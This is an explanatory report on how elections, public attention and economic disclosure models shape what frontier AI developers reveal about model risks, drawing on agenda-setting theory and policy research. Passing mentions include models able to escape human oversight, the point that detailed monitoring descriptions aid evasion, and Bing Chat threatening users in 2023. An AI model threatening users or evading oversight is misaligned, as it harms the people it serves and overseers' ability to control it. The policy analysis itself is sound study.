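# How changes of government and public salience shape AI safety regulation and disclosure

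## What is disclosed, who governs and what salience means

AI disclosure policy covers the laws, government orders and company promises that determine what AI companies tell others about the risks of their models. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, because they usually find out what a new model can do before anyone else. Some of what they find concerns dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or escape from human oversight. Disclosure means telling the public, a government or an outside evaluator what the company knows about a model's capabilities, risks, incidents or safeguards. A company may disclose because a law requires it or because it made a voluntary commitment, a public promise the law did not require.

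Governments decide what AI developers must disclose, and those requirements change. Since 2023 the US federal government has imposed a reporting duty on frontier developers and then dropped it, while California, New York and the European Union have written their own. Elections explain some of these changes, and accidents, lobbying, public attention and progress in what models can do may also have contributed. A developer deciding whether to report an alarming test result therefore has to consider both today's rules and those it may face in two years.

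### What developers know and whom they can tell

Test results are the most familiar kind of disclosure. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it can, for example, find exploitable flaws in software or guide a novice through acquiring a dangerous pathogen. The developer then publishes some of the results in a system card, a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also includes incidents in which a system caused injury, damage or a security breach, and near misses, in which harm was possible but did not occur. Near misses are easier to conceal. The incident databases that Kolt and colleagues examined recorded tangible harms from deployed systems but not near misses.

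A developer also knows how it uses its own unreleased models, while outsiders know very little about this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could report: which tasks it gives these models, how long they run without a human steering them, what share of the changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how much more capable the models are than anything on sale. Independent researchers can test released models, but they need the company to give them access to internal ones. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models.

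How much information a developer can safely share depends on the audience. Governments have the legal power to act on a warning, and some agencies can keep information secret, so Kolt and colleagues would give them nearly everything, including the architecture and data of training runs still under way. Independent experts, and rival developers who contributed reports of their own, would get the evidence on risks and safeguards but not the commercially sensitive account of how the company built the model. The proposal barely includes the general public. By contrast, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policy should often put public disclosure first, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources.

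Charnock and colleagues propose a public summary and a fuller confidential report for regulators and evaluators. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already works roughly this way. Developers publish their safety frameworks and send the state a confidential quarterly summary of the risks from internal use of their models.

Disclosure is hard to measure because it is split between the public and regulators. If a company cuts a section from its system card and sends the same material to a regulator, the government learns more, but someone who can read only the system card will record only a decrease in disclosure.

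### Why developers hold back

The most obvious reason for a company to withhold information is competition. A frank account of how it uses its models internally might reveal a new training run well before release, or show competitors a use they had not thought of. Charnock and colleagues add a less selfish concern, that if one company reveals it has moved a large share of its computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to hesitate to disclose unless they have some assurance that their competitors will run the same business risks. A law that binds every developer removes part of this objection, which is one reason a company might prefer a legal duty to a promise that it keeps alone.

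Some details are dangerous to publish. A report that explains exactly how a model helped with a pathogen is useful to someone who wants to make one, and a full description of a monitoring system helps people evade it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts whose participants favoured sharing broad findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold such details from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from a regulator with secure systems. A company that cites misuse to justify telling nobody probably has other concerns too.

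A developer may worry about liability, because if it reports a risk before it has a fix, the report may later be used in court as evidence that it knew. Participants in the workshop suggested safe harbours, legal provisions that shield a company from liability for what it reports in good faith. Jackson and colleagues write that without them, companies may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. More troublingly, Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about how closely companies examine their internal practices. If they are right, a stricter disclosure law could leave everyone knowing less. But these are arguments from incentives, and none of these researchers measured how often developers have skipped tests to avoid disclosing the results.

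Disclosing bad news also hurts a developer's reputation and loses it customers, investors and goodwill. Confidential reporting limits the damage, though as Charnock and colleagues admit, it cannot stop the regulator from being alarmed. Anonymous reporting protects developers more in theory, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess from the tests whose model it was.

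Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco as an industry that withheld damaging findings. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks. Charnock and colleagues are even less concerned, because they think a published framework gives regulators a written record to hold against developers later, leaving developers with only weak incentives to mislead. That seems too hopeful. A false record hurts a company only if somebody eventually checks it, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to internal models will struggle to confirm what a developer reports about them.

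### How easily a new government can undo a rule

A change of government is a change in who holds executive or legislative power, whether through an election, a resignation or the loss of a majority. How quickly a new government can remove a disclosure rule depends on the form its predecessor gave it. The forms used in the US federal government are listed below, from least to most durable.

- An informal agreement between officials and companies ends when either side stops keeping it, with no legal step at all.
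- An executive order, which is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, lasts until a president signs another order revoking it.
- To repeal an agency rule, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments from the public and give reasons that will stand up in court, which often takes a year or more.
- A statute stays in force until both houses of Congress pass a repeal, usually with sixty of the hundred senators willing to let it come to a vote, and the president signs it or Congress overrides the veto.

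This ranking describes formal repeal, but governments can also undo a law more quietly. Officials can stop enforcing a statute or leave the responsible agency short of staff. Congress can override a state law that the state has not repealed, which is called pre-emption. The ranking also reflects the American system. In a parliamentary system, a prime minister with a disciplined majority can repeal a statute in months. Still, politicians who expect to lose power have reason to care about the ranking. Political scientists use the term policy insulation for designing a rule or an agency so that the next government finds it hard to undo.

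The federal reporting duty rested on an executive order and ended with a change of government, as the ranking would lead one to expect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report the results of safety tests on their largest models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, on the day he took office.

California changed policy without a change of governor or governing party. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that aimed, among other things, to make developers more open about their safety practices. That same month he asked for the study that Bommasani and colleagues went on to write. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53. The two bills differed, however, so Newsom may have held the same opinion throughout and may have been waiting for a bill that suited it.

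### Concern and salience

Governments that want to stay in office watch public opinion, in which concern and salience are easy to confuse. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues, for example when they vote.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are an example. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a summary written for the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, describes a poll in which 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. But on the eve of the vote, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. People can want AI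 under human control and still vote mainly on living costs.

Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, works from a standard equation for how well a voter thinks of a politician. In its simplest version it reads:

U = a + B(b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …) + u

S₁ is the voter's position on one issue, Q₁ is the politician's position on it, and b₁ is the weight the voter gives it. This weight is the issue's salience, in the sense that matters for elections. The weights add up to one, so one issue can gain weight only if others lose it. B is negative, so support falls as the politician's position gets further from the voter's, and a and u stand for everything else.

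Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.05 and living costs a weight of 0.60, and the president stands four points away from her on AI and one point away on living costs. AI then contributes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 to her displeasure, and living costs contribute 0.60 × 1 = 0.6. Although she disagrees with the president more about AI, that disagreement adds only a third as much to her displeasure. With voters like her, a politician can oppose a disclosure law that most people would welcome and lose little support.

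The weight people give an issue is harder to measure than to define. Pollsters often ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much an issue matters with how badly it is going, so that people name the issue with the largest b × |S − Q|. An issue can matter a great deal and go unmentioned because people are content with it. And since the question asks for the top problem, mentions of AI could rise when a war ends or inflation falls, even if no voter cares more about AI. Asking for the most important "issue" instead barely helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the two questions get strikingly similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing. *A review of public issue salience* (Dennison, 2019) argues that political scientists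 have left the concept underspecified and at times contradictory. Claims that AI has or has not become salient should therefore be checked against the exact question the pollster asked.

### Causes that arrive together

Even with good measures, it would be hard to tell which influence changed what a government or company did, because the possible influences tend to occur at the same time. A month before the midterms, Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that fear of losing control of AI was becoming more pressing, that leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, that President Trump opposed a slowdown because of competition with China, and that data centres featured prominently in major races. If Congress passed a disclosure law in 2027, some people would credit the election,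 others the public's fears, and others the companies that asked for rules, and the order of events would fit all three explanations.

Much of this happens because models are becoming more capable. A stronger model can cause worse incidents and attract more coverage, raises the sums at stake for lobbyists, and gives its developer more dangerous capabilities to report. If system cards grow longer after an election, it may simply be because the models improved. Disclosure also draws public attention, since a system card that describes an alarming capability is news.

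A developer may also publish more in the months before an election than afterwards if it faces a regulatory threat, meaning that it expects rules to follow unless it acts voluntarily. Someone comparing the two periods would conclude that the election had reduced disclosure, even though the prospect of the election had increased it.

The effect of a change of government would be easiest to isolate in a year with no new model, incident or industry campaign, but AI policy has had no such year lately. In California, Governor Newsom stayed in office, so a change of government in the state cannot explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the next. But in the twelve months between those decisions, President Trump rescinded the federal order, Bommasani and colleagues delivered their study, the companies released stronger models and legislators wrote a different bill. Any of these could have influenced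 Newsom, and we cannot tell which did from the dates alone.

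## How theories of agenda-setting connect public attention to new rules

Political scientists who study agenda-setting, the process that determines which problems get officials' time, have proposed several mechanisms by which public attention could lead to new rules. If a mechanism is at work, it should leave evidence besides the rules themselves, such as a proposal that predates a crisis or a fall in demand for rules after they are adopted. Few researchers have looked for this evidence in AI policy.

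### From a problem to a rule

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) divides policymaking into three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem because of an event, a statistic or the failure of an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists refine proposals and drop those that look unworkable, too expensive or at odds with officials' values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest groups and whoever is in government. A new rule becomes likely when a policy entrepreneur, someone who works to promote a proposal, brings the three streams together during a policy window, a short period in which a stuck proposal can become policy. Schiff (2023) applies this theory to AI in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*.

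If Kingdon is right, an alarming AI incident should lead to few new laws where nobody has a worked-out proposal, and any law that follows should look a lot like something drafted earlier. A change of government can also open a policy window without any incident. But the theory is easy to misuse, because someone who already knows that a law passed can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that came before it. A fair test would have to count the times when all three were present and no law passed.

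In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland limited the term "focusing events" to sudden, fairly rare events that harm a particular place or community and that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Before such an event, companies and agencies that like the current policy can keep attention away from it. Afterwards, their opponents can draw attention to it with pictures of the damage. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the response depended partly on who was ready to use the event. A community of scientists and engineers was pressing for better earthquake policy, but there was no real equivalent for hurricanes.

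A system card that reports a dangerous capability would barely count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The harm it describes has not happened and is not tied to a particular place, and the developer knew about the capability before anyone else.

Schiff looked for the influence of such events in 63 AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US federal government had gathered on its AI website. He coded about 2,300 pages, paragraph by paragraph. Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events concerned what he calls traditional matters, such as military rivalry, technical advances and adoption by industry. Forty documents mentioned at least one such event, while only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest. Wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes had all been in the news, but the federal strategy documents rarely mentioned them.

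Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents but was the leading theme in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Schiff uses the policy stream to explain this, arguing that officials could accept ethical proposals that seemed to have a technical fix, as with privacy, but had little interest in sweeping ones. In 2019 the Commerce Department and its standards agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should include ethical considerations, but no clear idea of how to include them. A duty to report dangerous capabilities would have run into the same difficulty, since it needs tests that officials and developers accept.

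Schiff did all the coding himself, and he used "focusing event" more loosely than Birkland. Agencies writing about research funding and economic growth were also likely to cite economic events whether or not those events had influenced them, and scandals may have influenced legislators rather than agencies. The documents span the transition from President Obama to President Trump, but Schiff pooled them and left comparisons over time to later work, so his figures don't measure the effect of a new government.

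### How long attention lasts

Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to many problems follows an "issue-attention cycle", rising and falling whether or not anyone solves them. At first only experts worry. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe that a quick solution exists. When they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they grow discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. The original problem then gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes founded at the peak usually survive.

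On this account, disclosure rules should cluster soon after peaks of alarm, and an executive order issued at a peak may not outlast it. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, describes a fall in interest that looks like Downs's cycle. The United Kingdom held an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. But Whittlestone also lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition as possible reasons, and any of these would have produced the same decline. Downs expected the cycle only for problems that most people do not suffer from directly and that stop being exciting. AI may not meet the second condition, because companies keep releasing stronger models.

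Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), seeks to explain why policy can barely change for years and then change abruptly. In their account, officials have limited attention, so they leave most issues to a small group of agencies, companies and legislators who share a favourable view of the subject. Opponents who cannot win within that group spread a less favourable view and take the issue to another venue, such as a court or a state legislature. Each success attracts more attention and allies, which leads to further change.

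The prediction concerns the sizes of policy changes over many years. If governments adjusted smoothly to many independent pressures, the sizes would roughly follow a bell curve. Baumgartner and Jones expect more tiny changes and more huge ones than that, with fewer in between. Statisticians measure this with kurtosis:

K = average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴

Here x is the size of a change, μ is the average change and σ is the standard deviation. A bell curve has a K of 3, and a series with a few enormous changes has a much higher K. Researchers have found high values of K in the budgets of several countries. AI disclosure policy is too new for anyone to calculate a meaningful K. The theory does not predict when a sudden large change will come, but it gives reason not to read much into a few quiet years.

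Wlezien, whose work on salience also bears on this question, proposed in 1995 that the public behaves like a thermostat. In its simplest form:

R = P* − P

P* is how much policy people want, P is how much they have, and R, the difference between them, is their demand for more. Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 7 on a ten-point scale and the present rules are at 3, so R is 4. If a new law raises P to 6, R falls to 1, even though people still want the same strictness. If the next government repeals the law, R returns to 4. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on public spending, where support for more spending fell after spending rose.

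A modest disclosure law might therefore suit companies that want to avoid a stricter one, because it would satisfy part of the public's demand for regulation. But it would do so only if people noticed the law, and few people follow what system cards contain. The public's preferred level of regulation, P*, is also unlikely to stay constant as models become more capable. If a poll found more support for AI regulation in 2026 than in 2024, the cause could be the repeal of federal rules, which would lower the actual level, P, or greater fear of AI, which would raise P*. A question about whether people want "more" regulation can't distinguish between these causes, because it measures only the gap between P* and P.

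### Who gains when politics gets noisy

More public attention may make a rule more likely without settling who writes it. On that question, Pepper Culpepper's central claim in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, 2021). When few voters follow a technical issue, officials rely on companies for expertise and also want them to prosper, so they work out the rules together in private. Once voters care, politicians worry about seeming to favour business, and companies have to compete with other groups to be heard.

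Companies lose some policy fights that draw wide public attention and win others. In 2013, 67.9 percent of Swiss voters backed an initiative on executive pay that business opposed. But Swiss business defeated an inheritance tax by warning that investment would leave the country. German banks campaigned publicly against EU capital requirements, arguing that small firms would lose credit, and got the requirements loosened.

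*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) gives more weight than his earlier work did to structural power, the influence a company has because a government depends on its investment. It adds that salience restrains business only if voters learn what their government is doing, which is harder when different voters get their news from different sources. Even a populist government may confront one industry publicly while bargaining quietly with another. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks while it kept its bargains with German carmakers. A government could likewise fight AI companies in public over data centres while agreeing on disclosure rules with them in private.

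Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, seem to contradict Culpepper. They treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, and argue that it sped up the concentration of power in large technology companies and that these companies now act in all of Kingdon's streams at once. In a poster on the same research, they list how the companies do this. The companies fund academic research and journalism, which influence what people regard as a problem. They own digital infrastructure, which makes policies built on their products cheaper to carry out. They also pay for lobbying, finance political actors and exchange staff with government.

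I think Culpepper's prediction holds even though ChatGPT drew enormous attention and the companies grew stronger, because fame is different from salience. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey, taken two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, in which people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. By Culpepper's measure, AI politics was still fairly quiet, and he expects business to do well when politics is quiet. The launch also wasn't a focusing event of Birkland's kind, because it gave the industry's opponents no pictures of damage and it advertised the industry's product.

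The two sides also mean different things by power. Culpepper's claim is about who gets their way over a particular rule, while Khanal and colleagues mostly describe resources and access, and a company can have plenty of both and still lose. Comparing the claims would require recording, for a series of rules, what companies wanted, what they got and how salient each rule was.

The evidence so far does not establish that public attention moves AI policy against companies' wishes. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, finds that the United Kingdom changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis after generative models came out. Attention did move policy in that case, but the companies may not have opposed the change. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* counts 249 cases fitting patterns of industry capture in 100 articles about four AI policy events between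 2023 and 2025. Many of these cases involved the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Without a similar count for quieter events, we cannot tell whether attention helped or hurt the companies.

The failure in Congress of proposals to block state AI laws fits Culpepper's theory better. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* describes a coalition of opponents, from artists in Nashville to people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, who agreed on little except disliking the proposals.

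Khanal and colleagues have moved closer to Culpepper. In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), they argue that large technology companies can change how policy windows open, but that the results depend on political and institutional constraints. In an August 2026 article from NUS, his university in Singapore, Taeihagh accepted that public backlash can still block the companies. He also noted that AI-related investment drove roughly half of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, which gives the companies structural power on a scale few industries have. On present evidence, I expect AI companies to lose more often over children's safety or data centres than over what a system card must contain.

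### Whether to seek attention

If salience weakens business, people who want stricter AI rules have a reason to raise it. Leicht thinks that they should usually resist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI affects people through many indirect channels, so voters will struggle to tell which changes in their lives it caused.
2. Politicians who take up AI will attach it to causes they already campaign on, such as corporate power.
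3. Once AI is salient, support for rules will therefore follow the economy and the national mood more than the actual risks.
4. Some policies, probably including frontier safety rules, can do more harm than good if legislators get the details wrong.
5. Officials, companies and safety advocates can still reach careful compromises while few voters are watching.

Leicht concludes that advocates should keep such policies out of public attention for as long as they can, and prepare good proposals for the issues that will become salient anyway. He makes exceptions for large-scale redistribution in response to job losses, which would never pass quietly, and for stopping legislation, which a noisy coalition does well, as with the proposals to block state laws. He warns that the same coalition has trouble agreeing on what to enact. For example, safety advocates won the interest of Senator Bernie Sanders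 and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but in his view the result was an incoherent bill with almost no chance of passing.

Trippenbach and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that campaign on AI, make the case for mobilisation:

1. Most people favour strong AI regulation but rank the issue low.
2. When an issue ranks low, elites and institutions decide it.
3. In the United States, that currently means a powerful technology lobby and an administration sympathetic to it, so policy will favour speed over safety by default.
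4. Campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns have raised the salience of an issue and changed policy.
5. Worries about jobs and children motivate people more than extinction does, so campaigns should begin with those.

The two arguments differ on whether companies would accept a serious compromise without public attention. Leicht calls it rational for advocates to raise salience if companies refuse to compromise, and warns companies that refusing will bring them worse rules later. But his quiet negotiations then depend on a threat of regulation that somebody has to keep credible. If every advocate took his advice, companies would have less reason to bargain.

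Public anger about chatbots and children will probably lead to rules on that issue. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such demand to bring wider measures against AI risks as well, but they tested which messages people found most compelling, not which laws followed. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with policy results since 1945, but without the number of groups that tried and failed, campaigners can't use it to estimate their chances of success.

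Leicht's argument for keeping quiet is weaker for disclosure than for tighter controls, because precise drafting matters less for disclosure. A badly drafted ban on training large models could do the damage he fears. Flaws in a disclosure law would more often waste people's time, although they could also discourage testing.

Leicht raises a democratic objection to his own plan, that it delays the public's say. He answers that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution during their term and then let voters judge it, and he would give them at least until the next presidential election. Whittlestone would divide the work, with some organisations trying to raise interest, others developing policies that also serve growth or national security, and others drafting proposals for the next rise in attention. This fits Kingdon's theory well, since a policy window is of little use to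 people who have no proposals ready.

### Whether attention will come in time

Waiting for public attention makes sense only if it arrives while governments can still act on it. After 2023, some people who worked on AI risk became optimistic that it would. Governments had issued orders, held hearings and convened a summit before AI had caused any great harm, so the optimists inferred that regulation would come by default. They expected models to improve visibly over several years, public fear to grow and rules to tighten, which would let advocates concentrate on making the rules good. They were partly right, since California, New York and the European Union adopted disclosure rules, but the American executive order that had encouraged them lasted less than fifteen months.

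Others have used the term "risk awareness moment" for the point at which an audience becomes so worried about extreme AI risks that drastic measures become possible. The audience might be the public or a few senior officials. An accident could cause such a moment, but so could a film, a speech or a steady run of frightening test results, so the idea is much broader than Birkland's focusing event. The moment might never come if AI advances too abruptly. Even if it comes, governments may lack the time to act, fail to agree with rivals, or decide that the benefits justify the danger. The concept is useful for planning but hard to test, because we would recognise such a moment mainly by the measures that became possible after it.

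In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. He considers a regime in which governments ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power and keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centres. He identifies 15 developments that would undermine this regime and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. He rates company influence and states' refusal of international inspections as reversible, but rates five others as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in training methods.

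Better methods reduce the computing power that a given capability requires, by between threefold and sixtyfold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, then in three years, with the same training time, it would take about 3,700 chips at the low estimate and less than one at the high estimate. Because the range is so wide, nobody can say when monitoring large clusters would stop working, and Barnett therefore recommends acting early. Even if public attention later overcame an industry's lobbying, it could not erase knowledge of a training method or recover every copy of a model.

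If he is right, Leicht's plan to gain time until the next presidential election could do considerable harm. Disclosure rules would be affected less, because policies that rely on liability or on companies reporting their own results depend less on Barnett's monitoring regime. A government could still pass a disclosure law after it had lost the ability to stop dangerous training, but it would then be learning about models it could no longer contain.

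## Models of when a developer discloses under an uncertain political future

Economists have modelled voluntary disclosure since the early 1980s, mostly with companies and investors in mind, and political scientists have modelled governments that write laws while expecting to lose office. Few of these models were developed with AI in mind, but together they explain why a developer might report a finding before one election and conceal a similar finding before the next.

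### Why silence should fail

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently argued that a company able to prove its product's quality would disclose everything it knew, even if no law required it. Buyers would take silence as a sign of bad news, so any company with better news than buyers assumed would gain by disclosing it, a process economists call unravelling.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 would do better to reveal theirs. Once they do, the average of the silent group falls to 2.45, so more students reveal their grades, and this continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain from doing so.

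If developers disclosed safety test results the way students disclose grades, the developer with the safest model would publish first, and outsiders would grow suspicious of the others. Eventually even a developer with an alarming result would publish it, to avoid being suspected of something worse. Changes of government would then hardly affect disclosure, because developers would disclose under any government.

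The argument rests on three assumptions, none of which holds well for frontier AI: a company loses nothing by disclosing, outsiders know it has the information, and everyone agrees on what counts as good news.

### Why AI developers can stay silent

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when disclosure has a fixed cost. A company then discloses only results above a threshold T, which satisfies:

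T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Here x is the result, c is the cost of disclosing it, and the right-hand side is the average result among developers that stay silent. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer models, and that disclosure costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. Developers scoring below the threshold T stay silent and average T/2, so T − 10 = T/2 and T is 20. If the cost doubles, so does the threshold, and at a cost of 50 nobody discloses. Outsiders can work out the silent group's average, but they can't tell a developer with a score of 3 from one with a score of 19, which is the difference a regulator most needs to know.

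More detailed disclosures carry more risk. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a short list of safeguards reveals little, whereas filter thresholds and classifier weights allow proper testing but could help an attacker if they leaked. Developers may therefore have the most reason to withhold the most useful reports.

Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later result that companies withhold less when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information does them more damage. Estimates of AI risk are far from precise. Jackson and colleagues point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that there is no consensus on what qualifies. A developer can therefore withhold a rough estimate and lose little.

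Outsiders may also not know whether a developer has anything to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not help a competitor. One of his answers was that a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove it, so a manager who withholds bad news can be mistaken for an uninformed one. With the same safety scores and no disclosure cost, if outsiders believe that half of all developers have not run the relevant test, developers who have run it and scored below about 41 will stay silent. If outsiders believe that only one in ten has not run it, the threshold falls to about 24.

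Dye's model fits AI well. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to publish stress tests that reveal weak safeguards, and when a system card includes no stress test, readers can't tell whether the developer ran one. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on the incident after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Outsiders knew that something had gone wrong but not how much Microsoft had learned about the cause.

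A developer has a reason not to test its model if ignorance is a good excuse. Suppose a test is equally likely to produce a good result, worth 100 to the developer, or a bad one, worth 0, and outsiders value an untested model at 50. If the law forces the developer to publish any result, testing yields 50 on average, the same as not testing, and the test itself costs money. Testing is more attractive if the developer may hide a bad result, because it can publish a good one and otherwise pass for untested. A duty to disclose could therefore deter testing, as Kolt and colleagues feared, unless it comes with a duty to test. Developers have other reasons to test, including the wish not to release something disastrous, but a legislature would be taking a risk if it relied on those alone.

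Political uncertainty most directly affects the assumption that everyone agrees on what good news is. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng describe a risk-averse company that does not know what its audience wants. The company discloses middling information but withholds extreme information, because disclosing the latter could go very well or very badly depending on who receives it. One government might see an AI model that finds thousands of software flaws as a reason for restrictions, while another might see it as a military asset. Before a close election, a cautious developer might therefore keep quiet about such a model even if the good and bad outcomes balanced out on average.

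Rivals read warnings as well. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning allows defenders to patch software or tighten safeguards, but it may also lead a rival to infer that the laboratory has made progress, and to speed up its own research. The laboratory issues the warning if:

k ≤ b − Kx

A laboratory gains b from giving the warning, and preparing it costs k. The rival speeds up with probability x, in which case the laboratory loses K. The laboratory warns only if k is below b − xK. K is larger for an advanced laboratory because it has more of a lead to lose. In Ding's numerical example, b is 4, x is about 0.61, and K is 3 for an advanced laboratory and 1 for a less advanced one. The advanced laboratory warns only if k is below about 2.2, and the less advanced one only if k is below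 about 3.4. If k is 3, the less advanced laboratory warns and the advanced one stays silent, even though they have the same evidence.

This depends on the rival believing it can catch up. Ding notes that if the lead were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage the rival, and a laboratory might then disclose to deter it. There is some evidence that AI companies respond to each other's progress. OpenAI started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, though it was reacting to a rumoured achievement rather than a safety warning.

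### Disclosing to forestall stricter rules

Developers publish a good deal that no law requires, and the threat of regulation is one explanation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) point out in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that people who want regulation must first pay to organise and lobby for it, so companies can restrain themselves just enough to make the effort not worthwhile.

Suppose that a strict disclosure law would be worth 30 to campaigners and that winning it would cost them 20. If developers do nothing, the campaigners lobby and come out 10 ahead. If developers voluntarily disclose information worth 11 to the campaigners, the law would add only 19, which is less than the cost of lobbying, so the campaigners don't lobby. They gain 11 instead of 10, and the developers give up 11 instead of 30. If an incident then makes AI more salient and cuts the cost of lobbying to 5, developers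 have to disclose information worth more than 25 to prevent lobbying. They may prefer to risk legislation instead.

So public attention should increase voluntary disclosure up to a point, and a government that would veto any new rule should reduce it. Maxwell and colleagues found support for the theory in companies' releases of toxic chemicals. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found in experiments that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter regulation, especially when every company in an industry joined. An industry-wide pledge on AI disclosure would therefore probably do more to forestall a law than one developer publishing an unusually frank system card. Each developer is also tempted to let the others disclose, since a weaker threat of regulation benefits all of them.

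The conclusion that campaigners end up no worse off is less convincing for disclosure than for pollution, because it requires campaigners to know what they are getting. People can measure chemicals in a river without the factory's help, but they can't easily find out what a developer left out of a report. A developer might therefore satisfy campaigners with a report that looks more complete than it is.

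### When governments expect to lose office

A government that wants its disclosure rules to survive also has to plan beyond the next election. Terry Moe, whose work shaped the theory of policy insulation, argued that politicians who fear losing power will protect a new agency by writing detailed mandates, imposing rigid procedures, limiting political oversight and giving courts a larger role. These protections make the agency harder for opponents to sabotage, but also less effective and harder for its creators to steer. The loss of flexibility could be a serious problem in AI. A statute that names the exact tests developers must report would be difficult for a hostile successor to weaken, but even a friendly government would find it just as difficult to update when the tests become obsolete.

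De Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, revised the idea that uncertainty about elections always leads to insulation. He modelled two groups that compete for power again and again, so that each can punish the other later for dismantling its programmes. A simplified example gives the intuition. Suppose that each party gains 3 in every period in which its own programme is running and loses 1 in every period in which its opponent's is. If both parties leave existing programmes alone, each gets 2 in every period. If each repeals the other's programme on taking office, a party that wins with probability w gets on average:

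3w − (1 − w) = 4w − 1

A party that wins half the time gets a payoff of only 1 from a cycle of repeal, so it does better under mutual restraint. But a party that wins nine times in ten gets 2.6, so it has little reason to hold back. Close competition can therefore make laws less likely to be repealed, as long as both parties care enough about the future.

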